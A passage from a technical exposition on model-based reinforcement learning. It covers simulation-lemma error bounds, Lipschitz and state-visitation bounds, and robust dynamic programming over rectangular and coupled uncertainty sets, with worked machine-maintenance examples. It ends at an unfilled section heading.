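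$$|J_H(\pi,P) - J_H(\pi,\hat P)| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t-1) = \frac{\epsilon H(H-1)}{4}.$$

With discounting, the same steps lead to

$$\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound is proportional to $\epsilon$ and roughly quadratic in the horizon, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ acting as the horizon in the discounted case. If the planner must also learn the stage costs, each with an error of up to $\eta$, the finite-horizon bound increases by $\eta H$. This term is only linear in the horizon, so Luo and colleagues treat errors in the learned rewards as less severe than errors in the dynamics.

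### The tight bound

In the linear argument, the probability that the model misplaces can grow by another $\epsilon/2$ at every step. After $2/\epsilon$ steps the sum reaches 1, the most that can be misplaced, but it keeps growing. One simple fix is to cap it at 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the distance between the two state distributions after $H$ steps by the smaller of 1 and $H$ times the one-step error, with distance measured as half the L1 distance.

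Lobel and Parr get a better result by tracking the probability on which the two models still agree. Let $P_t(s)$ and $\hat P_t(s)$ be the probabilities of being in state $s$ at step $t$, and define the overlap

$$m_t = \sum_s \min\left(P_t(s), \hat P_t(s)\right).$$

Both models start in the same state, so $m_0 = 1$. Wherever they agree at step $t$, they next draw from two distributions that themselves overlap by at least $1-\epsilon/2$. Hence $m_{t+1} \ge (1-\epsilon/2)\,m_t$, which gives $m_t \ge (1-\epsilon/2)^t$. The shared probability contributes the same cost in both models. The rest is at most $1-(1-\epsilon/2)^t$, and at worst it costs 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Summing over the steps gives

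$$|J_H(\pi,P) - J_H(\pi,\hat P)| \le H - \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^H\right],$$

and with discounting

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}.$$

The two bounds are nearly equal for small errors. With $\epsilon = 0.002$ and $H = 50$, the tight bound is 1.21 and the linear bound is 1.23. The linear bound is the first-order expansion of the tight bound around $\epsilon = 0$, so no valid bound proportional to $\epsilon$ can be lower.

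Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that their bound is tight. The example is the machine from the earlier sections, translated from rewards to costs. Under one model a working machine never breaks, and under the other it breaks with probability $\epsilon/2$ per step, so the L1 distance between the models is $\epsilon$. The first model gives a cost of 0. Under the second, the machine is broken at step $t$ with probability $1-(1-\epsilon/2)^t$, and the sum of these probabilities equals the tight bound.

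The overlap argument applies to each step separately, so it still holds if the true dynamics change from step to step, provided they stay within $\epsilon$ of the nominal model. It also covers policies that use the whole history, because we can treat the history as the state. The example that attains the bound has fixed dynamics and no choice of action, so if the planner knows only $\epsilon$, letting the adversary vary the dynamics does not raise the bound. The large gap between fixed and time-varying adversaries appears only when the planner uses more detail about the set of possible dynamics.

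### The machine in numbers

For the machine, the nominal breakdown probability is 0.01 and the highest possible one is 0.02, so $\epsilon = 0.02$. With breakdown probability $p$, the expected cost over $H$ steps is

$$H - \frac{1-(1-p)^H}{p}.$$

Over 50 steps this is 10.5 for $p = 0.01$ and 18.2 for $p = 0.02$, an increase of 7.7. The lemma's bounds on that increase are looser:

| Horizon | Exact increase | Tight bound | Linear bound | Largest possible cost |
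|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 7.7 | 10.5 | 12.25 | 50 |
| 200 steps | 37.5 | 113.4 | 199 | 200 |
| Infinite, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 16.7 | 49.7 | 99 | 100 |

To bound the cost, the owner adds one of these numbers to the nominal cost. Over 50 steps, the tight version gives 21.0 and the linear version gives 22.75, both not far above the true worst case of 18.2. With discounting, the nominal cost is 49.7 and the true worst case is 66.4. The cost can't exceed 100, so the tight version's bound of 99.5 adds almost no information and the linear version's bound of 148.7 adds none.

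The linear bound is uninformative once the nominal cost plus the bound on the increase reaches the largest possible cost. Even with zero nominal cost, this happens at $H = 1 + 4/\epsilon$, which is 201 steps for $\epsilon = 0.02$. In the discounted case, it happens at $\epsilon = 2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.0202 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The machine's nominal cost is well above zero, so its linear bound is already uninformative at 119 steps. The tight bound on the increase never exceeds $H$, but its sum with the nominal cost is also uninformative from 160 steps on.

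The bound shrinks slowly as data are added. Lowering the discounted linear bound from 99 to 5 requires a radius of about 0.001. Under the L1 inequality, that radius requires about 390 times as many observations, or roughly 7.2 million for this one machine.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that a tighter analysis of the gap is impossible, so improvements must come from how the model is trained. This is right for bounds computed from $\epsilon$ alone, but knowing which dynamics are possible allows a tighter bound. For the same two models, the bound from $\epsilon$ is 10.5 and the exact increase is 7.7. The exact increase is smaller because the models disagree only while the machine still works, and a machine that breaks early under the worse model would often have broken soon afterwards under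 the nominal one.

### Planning in the wrong model

These bounds apply to one policy under two models. A planner that chooses its policy with the nominal model may also want to bound its loss against the best policy for the true dynamics. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under $\hat P$, let $\pi^*$ be the best under $P$, and let $\Delta$ be either version of the bound. Then

$$J(\hat\pi,P) - J(\pi^*,P) = \underbrace{J(\hat\pi,P) - J(\hat\pi,\hat P)}_{\le\,\Delta} + \underbrace{J(\hat\pi,\hat P) - J(\pi^*,\hat P)}_{\le\,0} + \underbrace{J(\pi^*,\hat P) - J(\pi^*,P)}_{\le\,\Delta} \le 2\Delta.$$

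The middle term is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ minimizes cost under the nominal model. The factor of two appears because the model can underestimate the cost of the policy the planner picks and overestimate the cost of the one it should have picked.

The model can overestimate the cost of one policy while underestimating the cost of another. Suppose the owner must choose one of two machines to run for 50 steps, and the model puts both breakdown probabilities at 0.01, with a negligible advantage for machine B. Machine A actually never breaks, and B breaks with probability 0.02. The owner picks B and pays 18.2 on average instead of 0. This difference is well above the single-policy bound of 10.5 and close to twice that bound, 21.0.

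In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, an agent estimates the value of several candidates and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the true value of the best candidate exceeds that of the next best by more than twice the estimation error, the agent picks correctly and the loss is zero. Someone who only needs an upper limit on the cost of $\hat\pi$ can ignore the factor of two.

### Continuous states

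The L1 distance rarely works for continuous states. If the real system moves an object by 1.00 and the model predicts 1.01, the two next-state distributions have no point in common, so their L1 distance is 2, the maximum, and it would stay 2 however small the error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For deterministic dynamics, it is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state.

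Suppose this one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere. Suppose also that the real dynamics $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that under the same action two states at distance $d$ lead to next states at most $Ld$ apart. Apply one fixed sequence of actions to the real system and to the model $\hat f$, and let $e_t$ be the distance between the real state $x_t$ and the predicted state $\hat x_t$. Then

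$$e_{t+1} \le \|f(x_t,u_t) - f(\hat x_t,u_t)\| + \|f(\hat x_t,u_t) - \hat f(\hat x_t,u_t)\| \le L e_t + \epsilon,$$

and since $e_0 = 0$,

$$e_t \le \epsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}\right).$$

We could equally split the error the other way and use the Lipschitz constant of the model. Asadi and colleagues prove the bound for random dynamics too, with $L$ as the smaller of the two constants, and they show that it is tight for deterministic linear systems. The table gives the sum in brackets, by which $\epsilon$ is multiplied:

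| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

If $L$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)$. At $L = 1$ the total can grow by $\epsilon$ per step. Above 1 it can grow exponentially, and even very simple problems can have constants above 1. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid world where a robot tries to move one cell and sometimes slips sideways. Obstacles raise the constant there to 2, which gives a bound of $1{,}023\epsilon$ after ten steps.

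If the stage cost changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two states, the total cost over $H$ steps differs by at most

$$K\epsilon\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left(1+L+\dots+L^{t-1}\right),$$

where the term for $t = 0$ is zero. At $L = 1$ this equals $K\epsilon H(H-1)/2$, so the growth is quadratic, as in the simulation lemma. For $K = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the bound is 4.0 at $L = 0.9$, 12.25 at $L = 1$ and 111 at $L = 1.1$. With discounting it becomes

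$$\frac{\gamma K\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)},$$

provided that $\gamma L < 1$. A discount factor of 0.99 thus tolerates Lipschitz constants only up to about 1.01.

If the policy reacts to the state, an error in the predicted state also causes an error in the predicted action. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) replaces $L$ with $L_f(1+L_\pi)$, where $L_f$ measures the sensitivity of the dynamics to the state and the action, and $L_\pi$ the sensitivity of the policy to the state. This is always valid, but it adds the effects of the two errors, whereas a good controller makes them cancel.

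In the pole example, suppose the true coefficient is 1.2 and the planner uses $u = -1.1x$. The next state is then $0.1x$, so the tilt shrinks tenfold at every step. But the formula uses $L_f = 1.2$ and $L_\pi = 1.1$, which give a constant of 2.52. The multiplier after ten steps is about 6,800, and the discounted bound exists only for $\gamma$ below 0.4. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids this by using a single Lipschitz factor for the policy and the model together. For the pole's nominal model that factor is zero, because the push cancels the tilt.

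Feedback also makes a difference to the pole. If the planner decides in advance on one push of $-1.1$ and then none, a true coefficient of 1.2 leaves a tilt of 0.1 after the first step. The tilt then grows by 20% per step and reaches 0.52 after the tenth.

Timor and colleagues tested their discounted bound on 525 combinations of system, policy and faulty model, and it held in all of them. In the median case, the bound was 29 times the real difference on systems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and 286 times on synthetic systems, although in a few cases it came within 0.1% of the real difference. All of these systems were deterministic. The bound also requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, and they leave open what happens otherwise.

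They also recommend learning representations of the state in which the Lipschitz constants are small, which lowers the multiplier, but they acknowledge that this may raise $\epsilon$. If the designer of the pole's controller forced the model's coefficient down to 0.9 when the true one was 1.1, the error would build up more slowly, but each prediction would be off by a fifth of the tilt.

### Does one error bound hold everywhere?

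All these results assume that $\epsilon$ bounds the error at every state and action. L1 balls that hold for all state-action pairs at once satisfy this assumption with the chosen confidence, but it is much harder to justify for a neural network. Luo and colleagues object that training minimises the average error over the recorded data, whereas the lemma uses the maximum error over all state-action pairs, which is hard to keep small in practice and hard even to assess.

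The two can be far apart. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the networks in an ensemble disagree at the state-action pairs in their own training data. On most datasets, a small share of pairs had disagreement far above the average.

Even the pole has no uniform error bound, because its nominal model is wrong by up to $0.1|x|$, which grows without limit as the tilt $x$ grows. The slope of the stage cost $x^2$ is also unbounded. If the tilt stays between $-1$ and $1$, we can use $\epsilon = 0.1$ as the error bound and $K = 2$ as the slope bound, but the planner must then also show that the tilt stays in that range.

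Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, build such a region from data. Let $L_e$ be the Lipschitz constant of the error itself, that is, of the difference between the true dynamics and the learned model. If no point of the region is further than $b$ from a training point, and the largest error at a training point is $e$, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

$$\epsilon = L_e b + e.$$

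In their one-dimensional illustration, $L_e = 0.19$, $b = 0.36$ and $e = 0.12$, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.19. Their planner accepts only plans that stay at least $\epsilon$ inside the region's edge, so that a one-step error cannot push the real system out of it.

The weak point of this bound is $L_e$, which can't be observed directly. The steepest slope between sampled points never exceeds $L_e$ and usually underestimates it. Knuth and colleagues fit an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes from many samples, then estimate $L_e$ as the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's upper limit. The stated confidence is exact only as the number of sampled pairs goes to infinity. Their full method needs three such constants, so 95% confidence in each gives about 86% confidence in the plan. That guarantee covers the whole run, whatever its length, but the method requires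 deterministic dynamics.

Ni and colleagues instead stop a simulated run when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. Luo and colleagues attribute the common practice of simulating fewer than ten steps to the quadratic growth of the error, but Ni and colleagues' runs routinely last 64 to 512 steps. The resulting policies did about as well as leading cautious methods over 33 datasets. This suggests that the worst-case growth is often far too pessimistic where the model is good, though a threshold on ensemble disagreement still provides no bound.

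### Errors along the states a policy visits

A model's error at a state that the policy never reaches can't affect the policy's cost. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* presents the simulation lemma as an exact decomposition, in which this is visible. In terms of costs,

$$J_H(\pi,P) - J_H(\pi,\hat P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{s'}\left(P(s'|s_t,u_t) - \hat P(s'|s_t,u_t)\right)\hat V_{t+1}(s')\right].$$

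The expectation is over the states that the policy visits in the real system, and each error is weighted according to how much the predicted costs-to-go of the possible next states differ. For the machine at $p = 0.02$, the formula gives exactly 7.7 over 50 steps. If we use only the average error at each step and multiply it by the number of steps left, we get 9.1. This is still below the tight bound of 10.5 because the error is zero once the machine has broken.

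*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) adapts a bound of this kind from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. The bound is difficult to use in practice because it averages the prediction error over the states the real system visits under the policy being evaluated. The planner can estimate this average by running the policy, but it has no such data for a policy it has never tried.

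If the data come from another policy, the bound needs a second term for the difference between the two. Luo and colleagues give a version for rewards of at most $R_{\max}$. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth over the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ the largest divergence between the two policies at any state. The values under the two models then differ by at most

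$$\frac{\sqrt2\,R_{\max}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + \frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the first term alone exceeds the maximum possible value of 100 unless $\epsilon_m$ is below 0.00005. By comparison, the machine's nominal model has a divergence of about 0.004 in the working state if the true breakdown probability is 0.02. The second term exceeds 100 unless $\epsilon_\pi$ is below about 0.00001, so the new policy would have to be almost identical to the old one. The formula shows why planners should stay near their data, but it is far too loose to serve as a cost bound at this discount factor.

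A model with a low average error on real states can also make useless predictions over many steps. Talvitie demonstrates this with a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at targets whose bullseyes move back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current screen alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. In simulation, the model with the lowest possible one-step error soon produces a screen that the real game would never show. It has no training data for such screens, so its errors multiply, and the targets disappear within a few steps. Another model has the same one-step error because it makes the same errors on real screens, but it recovers from them in simulation and predicts well enough for planning.

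Comparing the predicted and real distributions after each number of steps does distinguish them and gives a tighter bound, but training a model directly on that criterion is hard. Talvitie instead trains the model to predict the next real state from its own simulated one. When the environment is deterministic and the policy ignores the state, the resulting error gives a bound between the one-step and multi-step bounds. In stochastic environments this error can be misleading, because if a coin lands heads in the real run and tails in the simulated one, even a perfect model appears wrong at every later step.

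A planner that measures errors only at the states it visits can bound its cost but not its loss. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) applies the exact decomposition twice, as in the proof of the factor of two. This gives two error terms, one averaged over the states that the chosen policy visits in the real system and the other over the states that the best policy visits. If the model wrongly shows a good route as blocked, the planner never takes it, so its own runs never supply the data needed for the second term.

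A model with a lower average error can also be worse for planning. Vemula and colleagues describe a problem in which only the action at one state, A, matters much. A model that is wrong only at A has a lower prediction error than one that is right only at A, but the second model is better for planning.

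## Finite horizon, finitely many states: computing the worst case exactly

The bounds in the previous section are loose because they use only the size of the model's one-step error. With finitely many states and a fixed horizon, a planner can often compute the worst-case cost directly using robust dynamic programming, which is ordinary backward planning with an extra maximisation over the uncertain probabilities at each step. Whether the result is exact depends on whether the probabilities at different states can vary independently.

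### The backward recursion

Let $g(s)$ be the terminal cost, which the planner pays if the run ends in state $s$ (often zero). The recursion starts from $V_H(s) = g(s)$ and works back through the steps $t = H-1, \dots, 0$:

$$V_t(s) = \min_u \left[ c(s,u) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,u}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{t+1}(s') \right].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,u}$ contains every distribution over next states that some model in the uncertainty set assigns to action $u$ in state $s$. The minimising actions form the policy, and $V_0$ at the starting state is the bound on its cost. To check an existing policy, the planner uses that policy's actions instead of minimising over actions.

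For an L1 ball of radius $\epsilon$, computing the inner maximum only requires sorting the next states by cost-to-go, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions. The adversary adds $\epsilon/2$ to the probability of the state with the highest cost-to-go, or less if that would take it above 1. It subtracts the same amount from the probability of the state with the lowest cost-to-go, moving on to the second lowest if the first reaches zero.

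An L-infinity ball of radius $\delta$ instead limits the change in each probability to $\delta$, so the adversary can't always shift all the probability it moves to the costliest state. The adversary raises the probabilities of the costliest states one after another by up to $\delta$ each, and lowers those of the least costly states in the same way, until the two groups meet. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations for $n$ next states.

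### Three steps worked in full

Suppose the machine can be good, worn or broken, and its owner can run it or service it. Running costs nothing, a service costs 2 and always makes the machine good again, and a broken machine costs 1 per step and stays broken. After three steps the owner sells the machine, at a loss of 0 if it is good, 1 if it is worn and 4 if it is broken. The nominal probabilities for running are:

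| State before | Good next | Worn next | Broken next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Worn | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both rows have an L1 radius of 0.2, so the adversary can move 0.1.

At step 2, the last decision, if the owner runs a good machine, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from good to broken. The probabilities of good, worn and broken become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expected loss is $0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 4 = 1.0$. A service would cost 2, so the owner runs the machine. If the machine is worn, the nominal probability of good is zero, so the adversary takes the 0.1 from worn. Running then costs $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 4 = 2.2$, so the owner chooses a service at 2.0. A broken machine costs $1 + 4 = 5$.

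At step 1 the same calculation uses the new costs-to-go. Running a good machine costs $0.6 \cdot 1.0 + 0.2 \cdot 2.0 + 0.2 \cdot 5 = 2.0$. Running a worn machine costs $0.6 \cdot 2.0 + 0.4 \cdot 5 = 3.2$, and servicing it costs $2 + 1.0 = 3.0$. At step 0, running a good machine costs $0.6 \cdot 2.0 + 0.2 \cdot 3.0 + 0.2 \cdot 6 = 3.0$.

| | Good | Worn | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 0 | 1 | 4 |
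| Step 2 | 1.0 (run) | 2.0 (service) | 5 |
| Step 1 | 2.0 (run) | 3.0 (service) | 6 |
| Step 0 | 3.0 (run) | 4.0 (service) | 7 |

An owner who starts with a good machine can therefore guarantee an expected cost of at most 3.0. Planning with the nominal model gives the same policy, except that it runs a worn machine at the last step because doing so costs 1.9 under that model, just below the price of a service.

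| Policy | Cost under the nominal model | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the nominal model | 2.030 | 3.024 |
| Best for the worst case | 2.044 | 3.000 |

The change of policy matters little here. What the owner mainly gains is the knowledge that the cost could be 3 and not 2.

For the simpler machine from the earlier sections, the recursion sets the breakdown probability to 0.02 at every step and gives an exact worst case of 18.2 over 50 steps.

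### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the distribution of every state-action pair separately, without regard to the others:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,u} \mathcal{P}_{s,u}.$$

It is s-rectangular if the choices are separate across states but the actions within one state may be linked. Then $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$, and each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ lists one distribution for every action at $s$. A collection of L1 balls, one per pair, is (s,a)-rectangular. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study s-rectangular sets in which the actions at each state share a budget $\kappa$ of total deviation from the nominal model:

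$$\sum_u d_u(p_{s,u}, \hat p_{s,u}) \le \kappa.$$

Grand-Clément's quick test is that an uncertainty set is not s-rectangular if the transitions out of two different states share an unknown parameter, or if a constraint links their probabilities. By this test, the joint likelihood region is not s-rectangular.

The recursion never gives too low a cost, whatever the set, because the maximum at each state covers the true model's distribution there. If the set is rectangular, the cost isn't too high either, because combining the worst distributions found at each state gives a model in the set, and that model produces the computed cost. If the set is coupled, it may not contain that combination, so the computed cost may be too high.

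Grand-Clément explains the same fact by treating the adversary as the decision-maker. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary has its own decision process, in which an "action" at state $s$ is a choice of distribution from $\mathcal{P}_s$. Ordinary dynamic programming works because a planner's choice of action at one state doesn't restrict its choices at other states, and rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom.

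### What separate copies of a state concede

The worst distribution at a state can change with the number of steps left, so the combined model may need a different distribution at each step. One way to allow this is to treat "worn at step 1" and "worn at step 2" as separate states. This is harmless when the probabilities are known, but when they are uncertain, it lets the adversary change probabilities that may in fact be constant.

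The recursion can exceed the worst case for a fixed model even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. In a small example, state X costs 1 per step and leads to state Y with an unknown probability $q$ between 0 and 1, and otherwise back to X. State Y costs 3 once, and nothing afterwards. The set is rectangular because only X has uncertain transitions. The run has three steps and starts in X. The recursion allows an adversary to change $q$ between steps, so the worst case is $q = 0$ followed by $q = 1$, for a cost of $1 + 1 + 3 = 5$. If $q$ is constant, the expected cost is $3 + 3q - 2q^2$, which is at most 4.125, at $q = 0.75$. The recursion's value is about a fifth higher.

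For a given policy, the two kinds of adversary produce the same value if the set is rectangular and the same distribution is worst at every step, as in both machine examples. The values are also equal if the system can never return to a state. With discounting over an infinite horizon, they are equal for rectangular sets and stationary policies, because the time left never changes.

The gap in the earlier example, where ten steps cost 10 against one adversary and about 5 against the other, has a different cause. In that example, a single mixture governs both states. If each state had its own mixture, a fixed adversary could send the system from the first state to the second and back, and the cost would also reach 10.

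### When the planner should toss a coin

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, a deterministic optimal policy always exists. The adversary can choose the worst distribution for each action separately, so the planner gains nothing by randomising.

With an s-rectangular set, the adversary knows the policy's action probabilities but not which action the policy will draw. Suppose two actions each lead to a cost of 1 with nominal probability 0.1, and the adversary has an L1 budget of 0.2 for both together. If the planner always takes the first action, the adversary uses the whole budget on it and raises the expected cost to 0.2. If the planner picks between the actions with a fair coin, a change to either action's probabilities matters only half the time, so the expected cost rises only to 0.15, however the adversary splits the budget.

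This also suggests a way to solve the inner problem for budget sets. For any cost level $B$, the planner finds the smallest deviation that would raise each action's cost to $B$. If these deviations add up to no more than $\kappa$, the adversary can force a cost of $B$. If not, the planner tries a lower level. In the example, $B = 0.15$ takes a deviation of 0.1 for each action, which uses the whole budget. Ho and colleagues reduce the step to simple subproblems of this kind. They report solving such problems several orders of magnitude faster than commercial software, often only a logarithmic factor slower than planning with known probabilities.

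Grand-Clément points out that randomised policies would be hard to explain in health care, where the actions are treatments. The optimal probabilities can also be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states and a discount factor of 1/2, the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3 - 1$, or about 0.73. A planner who must avoid randomisation can use the (s,a)-rectangular bound, which is higher but holds for a deterministic policy.

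The s-rectangular set should also be convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. In the earlier example with a good and a bad action, the planner could learn from the first visit because the set contained only two models. If the set also contains their mixtures, a fixed adversary can choose the equal mixture, under which both actions lead to the bad state half the time. The planner then has nothing useful to learn, and the best guarantee for ten visits is an expected cost of 5 against either kind of adversary.

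### The price of rectangularity

Suppose a cost of 1 occurs with probability $\theta$ at the first step and with probability $1-\theta$ at the second, where $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected total is $\theta + (1-\theta) = 1.0$ for every $\theta$, so the true worst case is 1.0. The recursion maximizes over $\theta$ separately at each step, using $\theta = 0.6$ at the first and $\theta = 0.4$ at the second. Both costs then occur with probability 0.6, and the recursion returns 1.2.

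No single model in the set produces 1.2, but an adversary that can choose $\theta$ again before the second step does. More generally, the recursion is exact even for coupled sets if the adversary picks a new model at every step after seeing the current state and action, because only one distribution then matters at each step. The extra 0.2 comes from protecting against a change in $\theta$. If the same pair of steps repeats 100 times, the true worst case is 100 and the recursion returns 120.

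Coupling can change the best policy as well as the bound. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, with his rewards restated as costs and shifted to be non-negative, the system starts in one of two states with equal probability, and one decision ends the problem. A single unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both states:

| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| First | $p$ | 2 |
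| Second | 1 | $2 - 2p$ |

If each state is considered separately, its first action is best, and the worst-case cost is 1 in both. But $p$ can't be high for one state and low for the other. If the planner tosses a coin in the second state, a high $p$ raises the cost for the first state and lowers it for the second, a low $p$ does the reverse, and the worst expected cost falls to 0.75. A planner who knew the run started in the second state should not toss the coin, because the cost could then reach 1.5. The right action in a state thus depends on where the run might have started, which a recursion based only on future costs can't take into account.

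Starting from a coupled set and letting every state vary separately within it can greatly overstate the worst case. In the earlier example with 1,000 machines, the joint likelihood region allows at most about 12 expected breakdowns per step. Separating the states lets every machine reach a breakdown probability of 0.21, the region's limit for a single machine, which raises the expected total to 210. Exact intervals built separately for each machine allow 20. When using the recursion, it is therefore better to build a rectangular set directly from the data.

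### Coupled sets are hard in general

Evaluating a fixed policy over a general set is NP-hard, a result that Ho and colleagues credit to a 2013 paper by Wiesemann and colleagues. That paper also shows that, in some cases, every optimal policy is randomised and depends on the whole history.

Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that uses the problem of deciding whether a map with $n$ places and one-way roads has a route that visits every place exactly once and returns to the start. No efficient algorithm for this problem is known. In the proof, each place becomes a state with no choice of action. The uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities that follow the roads and satisfy a coupling condition, which is that the probabilities of entering each state add up to 1. Each step costs 0 in the start state and 1 in every other state.

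His version uses discounting, but the idea also works over $n$ steps. The cost reaches $n-1$ only if the system stays away from the start until step $n$. The coupling condition keeps the expected return time at $n$ or below, so the system must then return at exactly step $n$, which is possible only if the round trip exists. We could therefore use any efficient method for computing the worst-case cost to determine efficiently whether the map has such a round trip.

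This difficulty arises when many probabilities are coupled in complicated ways. If a single number $\theta$ determines them all, the expected cost of a fixed policy over $H$ steps is a polynomial in $\theta$. The planner can evaluate this polynomial on a fine grid and add a margin for the values between grid points.

An r-rectangular set, also called a factor model, is one structure between full coupling and full separation. Every transition distribution is a weighted average, with known weights, of $r$ underlying distributions, and the adversary chooses each of those separately. Such sets, which Goyal and Grand-Clément studied in 2023, suit problems in which a few common causes, such as the quality of a batch of parts, affect many states.

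The k-rectangular sets of Mannor and colleagues (2016) let the adversary's choice at one state restrict its later choices, but only in a limited number of ways. The planner can add the current restriction to the state and use the recursion again. For example, if at most three states may depart from the nominal model, the planner only needs to record how many have already done so.

There may be little more to find in this direction without further assumptions. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and coauthors that a general recursion works essentially only for the two rectangular forms, unless the costs also have a special structure.

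### How fast exact answers can be

For a finite horizon and an (s,a)-rectangular set, the recursion solves one inner problem per state, action and step. With L1 or L-infinity balls, sorting solves each inner problem, so 1,000 state-action pairs over 50 steps take 50,000 short sorts.

Recent theoretical work has focused on the discounted infinite-horizon problem, where repeating the recursion approaches the answer but may never reach it. Policy iteration can reach it. It computes a policy's worst-case costs, uses them to improve the policy, and stops when nothing changes. The question was whether policy iteration is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the data have.

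Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved a polynomial bound on the running time for L-infinity balls and a fixed discount factor. A 2021 paper had claimed a polynomial bound, but they found that its argument fails because it turns every corner of the uncertainty set into a separate action, and an L-infinity ball can have exponentially many corners.

Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to L1 balls and improved the L-infinity bound by a factor equal to the number of states. They also showed that exact answers are hard for $L_p$ balls with any other whole number $p$. The L2 ball, which limits the ordinary Euclidean distance, shows why. If no probability reaches zero, the adversary raises the expected cost-to-go by

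$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\left(V(s') - \bar V\right)^2},$$

where $\bar V$ is the plain average of the costs-to-go. Comparing the total cost with a threshold can then require comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that, and the problem has been open since 1976.

The hardness applies to exact comparisons, so it matters little for cost bounds. A planner can compute the square roots to many digits and round up, and the result is still a valid bound.

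### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object that the environment is often not adversarial. In their example, a drone flies in uncertain wind that doesn't depend on how the drone flies, so a policy designed only for the worst wind may be needlessly cautious. This objection concerns the choice of policy, since the worst-case bound holds whether or not the environment is adversarial.

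Several policies often have the same worst-case cost, and their remedy is a way to choose among them. One policy dominates another if it costs no more under any model in the set and less under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it, and they propose choosing a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort. They prove that such a policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets they consider, and compute it with little more work than the ordinary recursion.

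In their two-state example, restated in costs, the first state costs 1 per step and the second costs nothing. The first action leads from the first state to the second with probability $\xi$, and the second action does so with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst case is $\xi = 0$, when neither action leads out of the first state, so every policy is equally robust. A standard algorithm might return any of them, even though the second action is better for every other $\xi$. Over two steps with $\xi = 0.25$, the second action gives an expected cost of 1.5 and the first gives 1.75.

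The best-effort rule doesn't raise the worst-case cost, but it only breaks ties. In the earlier choice between a cautious action that always costs 6 and a risky one that costs 1 or 7, the cautious action is the only robust optimum. The rule keeps it because the risky action costs more under model B and so doesn't dominate it. A planner who finds that answer absurd needs a smaller uncertainty set or a different objective, such as the loss.

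The extra cost of a robust policy varies from problem to problem. For the machine with three conditions, the robust policy's cost is only 0.014 higher than the best policy's if the nominal model is right. Much of the apparent caution can also come from the shape of the uncertainty set. Ho and colleagues say that s-rectangular sets are less conservative than (s,a)-rectangular ones and typically lead to better policies when the sets come from data.

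### When the planner can't see the state

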